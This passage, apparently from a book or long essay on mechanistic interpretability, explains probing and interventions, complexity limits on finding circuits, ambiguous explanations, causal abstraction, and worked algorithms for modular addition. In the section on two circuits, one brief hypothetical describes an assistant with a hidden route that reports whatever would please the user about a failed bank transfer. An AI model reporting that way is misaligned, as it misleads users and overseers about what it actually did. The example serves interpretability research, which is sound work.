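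Philosophers known as mechanists describe this sort of exchange more generally. They hold that explaining something means identifying the parts responsible for it, what each part does and how they are organised. Carl Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole system does, and setting the system to its task should change what the part does. For example, drugs that block certain receptors in a rat's hippocampus make the rat worse at learning its way around, and cells there become active as it explores. Interventions in both directions connect the psychological and physical levels, so neither has to replace the other.

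Bechtel has emphasised that researchers usually begin with a rough guess that some part performs some function, then revise their ideas of both the part and the function. Scientists once thought that a single area at the back of the brain was responsible for vision. When they found that other areas dealt with motion or colour, they revised both their map of the brain and their idea of what seeing involves. This partly resolves Fodor's difficulty about not knowing what to look for, because researchers can start without the right theory if the one they have is good enough to improve with evidence.

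*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) gives the example of a small artificial network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. To do this, the network has to work out which points in the two images come from the same point in the scene. When the researchers traced its weights, they found that it relied mainly on negative weights, which suppressed false matches, and not on looking for correct matches, as the obvious theory would suggest. They already knew what problem the network solved, and used its weights to correct their idea of how it solved it.

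Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that a complete mathematical description of a model would be useless by itself as an explanation of what it does. They also make the mechanists' case that behaviour alone is a poor guide, because a model can pass a test in a different way from people. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that should not have affected the answers, and the model did much worse. Well-known versions of the stories had almost certainly been in its training data.

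Millière and Buckner also warn against relying on probes. Suppose someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents it. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require three things before a pattern of activation counts as representing something: the pattern must carry the information, the model must use it for the task, and the model must be capable of getting it wrong. A probe can establish only the first, and testing the second requires an intervention.

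Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues developed one that removes a chosen kind of information. They train a probe to detect some property from a list of activations $x$. If the probe's weights are $w$, they can remove the information it relies on by computing

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The probe now gives the same answer whatever the input. They train a new probe on what is left, remove what it finds, and repeat until no simple probe can detect the property. Then they test whether the model has become worse at its task.

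In 2021 they used a variation on this method to study grammar in BERT, a language model from Google. In "The skater that the officers like is happy", the verb "is" has to agree with "skater" and not with the nearer word "officers". A speaker gets this right by knowing that "is" stands outside the clause "that the officers like". They hid the verb, had BERT predict it, and altered the activations so that they wrongly represented the missing verb as inside the clause. BERT became more likely to make the verb agree with "officers", as it should if it used clause boundaries as the grammar requires. Altering the activations in the opposite direction reduced its errors.

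The experiment depended on a theory that linguists had developed by studying sentences, without access to anyone's brain. The researchers used it to decide what to look for and which errors to expect. The experiment could still have proved them wrong about BERT, because if the model had chosen the right verbs by some other means, changing its internals as they did would have made no difference. Grammar is a favourable case because linguists agree on the rule, and it makes a definite prediction for each sentence. Theories of belief and deception make much vaguer predictions about what should happen when someone alters a particular pattern inside a model.

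## Mathematical limits on reading a function off its parts

Ravfogel and colleagues knew which grammatical property to look for in BERT, so they could test for it directly. Researchers more often want to find whichever parts carry out a task. Theorists have proved that, even with access to all of a model's weights, some searches of this kind would take impossibly long and no program could complete others for every system. They have also shown that a successful search with the same access can find several explanations that disagree.

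### How quickly experiments multiply

Jonas and Kording broke each of the 6502's 3,510 transistors, one at a time. Single lesions are not enough when a part has a backup, but breaking the transistors two at a time would have taken 3,510 × 3,509 ÷ 2 lesions, or about 6.2 million, and three at a time about 7.2 billion. There are $2^{3510}$ possible sets of transistors of any size, or about $4 \times 10^{1056}$.

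A search can be fast even when the number of possibilities is huge. A satnav quickly finds the shortest of the many possible routes between two cities because it can rule out most of them without examining them. Searching for circuits would be manageable if it allowed a similar shortcut.

### Finding the smallest circuit

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that there is almost certainly no efficient method that always finds the smallest sufficient circuit in a multilayer perceptron. In this type of network, which most language models contain as blocks, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A circuit is "sufficient" if it gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is removed. The problem is to decide, given all the weights, an input and a number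 $u$, whether some sufficient circuit has at most $u$ units.

This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. The hardness results depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

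To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one can show how to convert a known NP-hard problem into a case of it. Adolfi and colleagues used the clique problem, which is to decide, given some points with lines joining some of them, whether there are $k$ points that are all joined to one another. When $k$ is 3, this means looking for a triangle.

For example, the proof turns a drawing of four points, A, B, C and D, and four lines, AB, AC, BC and CD, into a network of 10 units, with one for the input, one for each point, one for each line and one for the output. The input unit sends a 1 to each point unit, which passes it on to the units for the lines that meet there. Each line unit adds the signals from its two points and subtracts 1, so it gives 1 if both points are present and 0 if either is missing. The output unit adds up the line units and gives 1 if the total is more than 2. In the whole network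 the total is 4, so the output is 1.

Eight of these units can give the same output. The circuit must include the input unit and the output unit, which leaves six. It must also include at least three line units and both points of each, so it has room for only three points. Three points have three lines among them only if they form a triangle, as A, B and C do. The circuit therefore leaves out D and CD. If the four lines had formed a square instead, any three of them would have touched all four points, and the smallest circuit would have had 9 units.

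The same construction works for a drawing with $V$ points and $E$ lines:

$$\text{network} = V + E + 2 \text{ units}, \qquad \text{circuit} = \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2 \text{ units}$$

A circuit of that size exists exactly when the drawing contains $k$ points that are all joined to one another. A triangle is easy to spot among four points, but 100 points contain about $10^{29}$ groups of 50. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would also find fully joined groups quickly, because anyone could turn the drawing into a network and look for the circuit. The network has only four layers and weights of 0 or 1, however large the drawing is, so making networks shallower or their weights simpler would not make the problem easy.

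### Settling for a larger circuit

Researchers can often manage without the smallest circuit. A popular automated method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. In the 10-unit network, a method like this might start by removing D. That silences CD, so the method can remove it too and end with the 8-unit triangle. But if it starts by removing AB, the lines AC, BC and CD still add up to 3, and removing any other unit now changes the output. The method then stops at a working circuit of 9 units, including D, which the smallest circuit doesn't need.

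One unit more than the smallest circuit hardly matters, but a method might miss by much more on a large network. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. Suppose a method never used more than 10 extra units. Given 11 linked copies of a hard network, it would have to find the smallest circuit in at least one copy, because 10 extra units cannot be spread over 11 copies. They also ruled out fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, and several kinds of method that are allowed occasional errors. They did not rule out a method that always finds a circuit no more than, say, twice the smallest size.

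Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined many more questions of this kind. Finding the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output is NP-hard too. But there is a fast way to find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output on one input and contains at least one unit known to be essential. Such a circuit may also contain any number of units that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that methods like Conmy's often produce interesting results because those methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

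It's also quick to find every unit that responds strongly to all of one set of inputs and weakly to all of another, since this only requires running the network on those inputs and reading the activations. Such a unit is something like Marr's grandmother cell.

The problem becomes harder when a circuit must match the network on every possible input. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs might mean trying each of them, and a network with only 100 binary input variables has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference in difficulty to help explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other data.

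These results concern worst cases. Nobody trained the 10-unit network, and a proof that no fast method works on every network tells us little about how methods will do on the networks people train. Engineers regularly solve very large examples of another NP-hard problem, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. As Adolfi and colleagues point out, researchers can translate the one-input circuit problem into satisfiability and use the same software. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

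Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree and often find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weak, since poor methods would also disagree on an easy problem. Still, their results show that full internal access does not guarantee a quick answer. The results matter less for a narrow question, such as whether an assistant detected that a bank transfer failed, because answering it may not require finding the smallest circuit.

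### Reverse engineering every possible system

Lazebnik judged understanding by whether someone could fix a radio. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) turned this test into a mathematical definition. A system consists of nodes that store values and update them step by step, and an intervention changes what one node computes at one step. To reverse engineer the system, someone must write a short program that takes a description of a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that would produce it. The program has to be short so that it cannot simply store the effect of every possible intervention.

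One of their examples is a square grid of nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal from one corner to the other. Altering only the nodes on a straight line between the diagonal and another node redirects the message to that node. A program that follows this rule is very short even for a grid with a million nodes.

Gurushankar and Grover proved that no program can do this for every system, using a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as answering "yes" to at least one input. For each such property, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. In the example, given any program X, one can write a second program that runs X first and then answers "yes" to every input. The second program answers "yes" only if X stops, so deciding whether it ever answers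 "yes" would also decide whether X stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another will stop.

Suppose a program could reverse engineer every system. It could then find the smallest set of interventions that would give a system the property. That set would be empty exactly when the system already had the property, so the program could decide whether any system has it. Rice proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it for every system. Gurushankar and Grover's proof holds even with no limit on the length of the summary.

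However, their proof requires nodes that can store infinitely many values, such as any fraction. A language model on a real computer stores each number with limited precision and accepts a limited amount of text, so it has finitely many inputs and internal states. Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that the problem is decidable for such systems, because a program could in principle check every case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) similarly reports that, for a version of the transformer, it is undecidable in general whether any input makes the network answer "yes". The problem becomes decidable if input length is limited or, for a practical class of these networks, if the arithmetic has fixed precision, though the computation may still take very long.

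The theorem therefore does not apply to a finite-precision network with a bounded run, but checking its behavior exhaustively can still take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could try them all. A model that can keep saving notes to outside files comes closer to the theorem's conditions, although any actual run uses a finite amount of memory.

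Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every system. Programmers often prove properties of particular programs, and Gurushankar and Grover could reverse engineer their grid. Gurushankar and Grover also see no natural reason to look for the smallest intervention on an artificial network. A surgeon wants to operate on as few places in a brain as possible, but a programmer can change a thousand weights as easily as one. For language models, the amount of computation required is the more serious obstacle.

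### Two circuits for one function

A search may also end with more than one answer. The "exclusive or" function, XOR, gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. Here are two circuits that compute it:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND } (a \text{ NAND } b)$$

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

The first circuit checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks for each of the two acceptable combinations, 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

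| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ OR $b$ | $a$ NAND $b$ | $a$ AND NOT $b$ | $b$ AND NOT $a$ | Output of either circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits always give the same outputs, but anyone who can see their wires can easily tell them apart. When both inputs are 1, the OR wire in the first circuit carries a 1, while both inner wires of the second carry 0.

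Suppose a network contains two different circuits that each compute XOR, and it outputs 1 if either circuit does. If a researcher removes the second circuit, the first still computes XOR, so it passes the usual test of a circuit. The second also passes if the first is removed. Two researchers could therefore each publish a complete, faithful circuit and disagree about how the network computes XOR. Holding any one of the four inner wires at 0 would not help them, because the other circuit would still give the right answer. They would have to disable a wire in each circuit at once, which is why it matters to test lesions in pairs.

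Even a single circuit can be read in more than one way. Suppose the OR unit is off when both inputs are 0 and on otherwise. A researcher who treats "on" as 1 will say that the unit detects whether any input is 1, while one who treats "off" as 1 will say that it detects whether both inputs are 0. If the second researcher also treats "off" as 1 for the NAND unit, that unit becomes an AND, and the final AND becomes a NOR, which gives 1 only when both its inputs are 0. Both descriptions correctly predict the effect of every intervention.

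Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found ambiguities like these in small networks trained on logical functions, for which they could list every candidate explanation. They tried two common strategies. The first was to find a circuit and then work out what it does. More than one circuit could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second was to propose a procedure and then look for it in the network. Several procedures could match the same network, and the same procedure could match it in more than one place.

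They suggested that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This works well for the two readings of the OR unit, which arguably differ only in their labels, but less well for the network with two circuits. Someone who knew only the first circuit would wrongly predict that disabling the OR wire would ruin the output.

Similarly, an assistant might have one route that reports the bank's response to a transfer and another that reports whatever would please the user. As long as transfers succeed, both routes produce the same report, so either could seem to explain it. A researcher would need to test a failed transfer, or disable one of the routes, to find out which controls the report when the two differ.

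### Mappings that fit any network

An interpretation of a network needs a mapping, a rule for reading the values in a proposed procedure from the network's activations. With the OR unit, the only choice was whether "on" meant 1 or 0. In a large network a value might be spread across many units, so researchers often train a second program to find the mapping.

Researchers test a proposed procedure by swapping values between inputs. Suppose the procedure is the first XOR circuit. They run the network on the inputs 0 and 0, but replace the value of the part thought to represent "$a$ OR $b$" with its value from a run on 1 and 1. The OR value is now 1 and the NAND value is still 1, so the procedure predicts an output of 1, although XOR gives 0 for both pairs of inputs. If the network also outputs 1, it behaves as if it used that intermediate value. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs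 and count how often the prediction is right. This approach is called causal abstraction.

In symbols, let $h$ be the network's activations on the first input and $h'$ its activations on the second. The mapping $\phi$ translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the value in question. The altered activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) \text{ with those coordinates copied from } \phi(h')\big)$$

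where $\phi^{-1}$ translates them back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test rules out almost nothing if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, any procedure that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. First, the possible inputs must form a finite or infinite list, as they do for text. Second, each layer must keep enough information to identify the input. Third, each layer must be capable of leading to every possible output. Fourth, the network must have enough units in the right order to match the procedure's steps. Fifth, the network must perform the task correctly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues argue that real networks nearly meet the second and third assumptions, though they mention exceptions.

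Roughly, the test becomes empty because the mapping itself can perform the computation attributed to the network. If a layer still identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, calculate any intermediate value the procedure requires, and choose activations that make the network give the predicted output. For example, it could match a network to a procedure that checks whether a transfer failed before writing a report, even if the network made no such check.

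The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one test, a model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text breaks off just as Kristi is giving it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed procedure for this task first works out the order in which the names appear. Using a flexible mapping, Sutter and colleagues matched this procedure perfectly to language models with random weights. The method therefore failed a null control, which is a test on a system that should contain nothing to find.

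Some flexible mappings failed. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, one procedure matched only about half the time, whatever type of mapping Sutter and colleagues tried. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists but not that training will find it. They think their mapping program was too small to find it in this case.

A mapping that has only memorised its examples should fail on new ones. The researchers' mapping had low accuracy on names it had not seen in training. So anyone who uses a flexible mapping should test it on inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, and also on an untrained network.

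As a more common safeguard, most researchers allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the coordinates but cannot bend them. In the task with the names, the accuracy of these mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, as one would hope if they were detecting something real in the model. But they sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that linear mappings too can learn part of the task. They will also miss any information that a model stores in a nonlinear form, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it isn't there. Hewitt's steering patterns, which pushed a model towards an unrelated task when added together, are one reason to doubt that models store everything linearly.

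A stricter rule would allow a mapping to use only whole neurons. Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main role gives this rule some support, but such mappings generally performed worst in the network that compared pairs. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be, and advise choosing case by case.

### Comparing explanations without writing them down

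If one network can have several explanations, it's hard to say when two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They use this definition to compare networks without first working out what either does.

The method starts by making variants of each model. The researchers change parts that do not affect how it performs a task, so each variant should still use the same procedure. They then compare activations by checking how well a linear transformation can turn one model's into another's. If two models use different procedures, two variants of the first model should resemble each other more than either resembles the second. If the models share a procedure, there should be no consistent difference. In each of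 $n$ rounds, the method makes one such comparison starting from each model. If $s$ is the number of times that the two variants of one model were the closer pair, then

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right|$$

The score is close to 1 if this happens half the time, and 0 if it happens every time.

Sun and Toneva ran a known-answer test with six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list and check the result, and the other two count to find repeats. They built a network by hand for each procedure and made 100 variants of it. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

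They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task like the one about the mango. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 shared a circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes shared a different one. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected. If the method is reliable, researchers could study how a Pythia model with 160 million weights does this task and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

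Researchers cannot tell from a high score what the shared procedure is. The method also compares activations linearly, so it relies on part of the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned. Sun and Toneva made the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia using circuits that other researchers had already found, so for a new task someone would first have to find the circuit.

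## Small networks whose algorithms researchers have worked out

The most complete circuits researchers have found are in small networks trained on a single mathematical task. They used full internal access to recover procedures that nobody had programmed, and these results are the best evidence that such access can yield understanding. Later researchers used the same access to revise most of the accounts of these procedures.

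### Adding by turning a circle

The best-known task is addition modulo a prime number $p$, in which numbers wrap round at $p$ as hours do on a clock face. If $p$ is 5, then 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 is 2 more than 5. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and one layer of 512 neurons, with about 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

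The network turns each number into an angle. For some whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $n$ becomes the angle $2\pi kn/p$. Adding two angles then adds the numbers, and the wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only for the right answer.

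With $p = 5$ and $k = 1$, each step is 72°. The number 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Together they make 504°, or 144° after a full turn, which is the angle for 2. The scores are:

| $c$ | $a+b-c$ | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 360° | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it needs an identity from school trigonometry to add them:

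$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For 216° and 288° this gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, the cosine of 144°.

A single frequency works poorly when $p$ is 113, because the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

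### What supported the account

Nobody had planted this algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues had no known answer to check their work against. They began with the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were at all strong in the weights that encode the inputs, and the later layers used five of them. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the predictions became much worse. When they deleted everything except the five, removing whatever the formula left out, the prediction error fell by 70%. The researchers had a formula for what the parts compute, whereas the lesions on the 6502 had shown only which transistors a game needed.

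The network soon got every training sum right but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the network's algorithm used, they could measure how well the network did at each stage with only those frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found that the circular procedure had formed gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while performance on new sums stayed flat. The abrupt rise came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of measurement. However, the researchers had to know the finished circuit first, and they could not predict when the rise would come.

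The discovery relied heavily on existing mathematics. Tom Lieberum noticed repeating patterns inside a small network of this kind, and Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm. The Fourier transform was an obvious tool for them because mathematicians have long used it to study anything that repeats in a cycle.

Researchers with access to every weight in a network can still miss its structure if they lack the right mathematics. In 2024 Hiroki Furuta and colleagues, who had such access, reported that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime $p$ used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the apparent lack of pattern to the order in which they had listed the numbers. When $p$ is 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are $2^0$, $2^1$, $2^2$ and $2^3$ modulo 5. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, and wrap round at 4 to get 1, the exponent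 of 2. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, and the pattern appears when the numbers are listed in order of exponent.

### A second algorithm, and doubts about the first

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with $p = 59$ and changed one detail. In some of them they fixed the attention layer so that it always gave the two inputs equal weight. These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint between two points on a circle lies in the direction of half their total angle, or exactly opposite, so doubling its direction gives the total. The researchers called this the Pizza algorithm, because the region for each answer looks like a pair of slices, and they called the earlier one the Clock. The Pizza's score is

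$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the score for a right answer depend on how far apart the inputs are, as in these sums modulo 5, which all give 2:

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

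If two points are directly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. No pair is exactly opposite when $p$ is odd, but many are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the one-circle network's scores, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75%.

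Neither group had explained how the layer of neurons did its part. They described what went in and what came out, and treated the rest as a black box. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for Pizza networks. With $\theta = 2\pi k/p$, the neurons together approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0, \cos\left(\tfrac{\theta(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right) \cos(\theta c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta(a+b-c))$$

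Each neuron has its own value of $\varphi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues also found that the networks use extra circles, at twice each main frequency, to handle inputs that are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such circles but thought they made little difference to the predictions.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), a group centred at McGill University, questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, so each frequency instead picks out a group of answers that lie close together on its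 circle, and the network outputs the answer that best fits all the groups. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies will grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did when the researchers trained networks on many different moduli.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the inputs to the neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published. In both networks, the inputs for a given frequency formed a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

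Much of the 2023 account still holds. All these researchers agree that the networks turn numbers into waves of a few frequencies and combine them so that the right answer scores highest. The revisions concern the steps in between, which the original ablations hardly tested. They showed which waves mattered and how the output layer used them, but not how the neurons produced them. The disagreement is also partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Zhong's two kinds of network differed in their outputs, and anyone who wants to predict which sums a network handles less well needs to know about that difference, even if both kinds use the same general method.

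### Two accounts of the same rearrangements

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation from the set. Another example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A network can learn to take two of these rearrangements and output the one equivalent to doing both in turn.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use a general form of the circle algorithm. Each rearrangement $g$ has a matrix $\rho(g)$, a square grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. In their account the network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

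$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer. For addition modulo $p$ the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes twice the cosine in the Clock. A group has several possible sets of matrices, known as representations, and two of them accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores. Which representations a network learned varied between training runs.

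In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, most neurons received only a few distinct values, which depended on where each permutation sent particular objects.

Suppose a neuron checks whether object 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place. The second rearrangement moves whatever is in some place to place 5, and the neuron receives that place's number with the opposite sign. If the two places are the same, object 1 ends up in place 5 and the numbers cancel. Five objects and five places make 25 such checks, which are enough to identify any rearrangement.

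These neurons turn negative totals into 0, so one neuron cannot distinguish a negative total from a true match, and other neurons have to make up for this. Stander and colleagues replaced that step with one that makes negative totals positive. The network still got everything right, and its prediction error fell, as expected if their account was correct. They also proved that counting the checks on which two rearrangements agree gives scores that correlate with the trace, so the match between the trace and the network's scores could not show which of the two accounts was correct.

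Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. Chughtai's group correctly reported that each neuron draws on a single representation, but did not explain the neurons' calculation. Stander's group was right about the distinct values, but many sets of weights would produce such values, including some that would give wrong answers. Their account also didn't explain why each neuron uses only one representation.

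In the most common circuit, the missing structure was a set of five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The weights contain these points, and every rearrangement of the objects moves them onto one another. For four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. The circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, including each point paired with itself, so it needs 25. A different representation, also with four dimensions, needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons. This explains the puzzle of why Chughtai's networks had learned the second representation much less often.

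Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which Stander's account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. An account can therefore fit the results of a series of sensible interventions and still be wrong about the network.

Stander and colleagues could test every input, and mathematicians had already listed all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five objects, so a program could check which subgroup best matched each neuron. Even with these unusual advantages, they found it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". Theorists are now trying to predict what such networks will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that a simplified two-layer network learns a group's representations one at a time, in an order set by how the inputs are encoded. This gives researchers a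 better idea of what to look for, but only for this family of tasks.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every input also proves this, but that proof is very long. A good explanation shortens it by showing that many cases need no separate check. The researcher must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A better explanation therefore gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. The test measures both brevity and faithfulness, but it does not settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

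Researchers trained 151 small networks, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, but because of how these networks are structured, most don't need to be checked separately. For example, if a network is right about every input that ends in 7, has 31 as its largest number and contains at most one of 9 and 20, it must also be right about the input 9, 20, 31, 7.

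| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation (best version) | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are right 99.9% of the time, regardless of which proof is used. The guarantee falls to 70.2% because the weights contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and the proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. In practice they mostly cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for this, and the worst-case error grows quickly with each step of a calculation. This is a serious obstacle for language models, which have dozens of layers.

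Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare accounts of 100 networks trained on the group of permutations of five objects. Proofs based on Stander's account gave a lower bound of 0% on the accuracy of every network. Proofs based on Wu's account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input, but 0% for roughly half. Many of the networks in that half had a different structure, such as missing pairs of points. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so without the proofs Wu's team might have believed that they understood every one.

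A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have done so clumsily. Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores an approach that starts from features that a second network finds, much as a sparse autoencoder does.

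### How large a network anyone has explained

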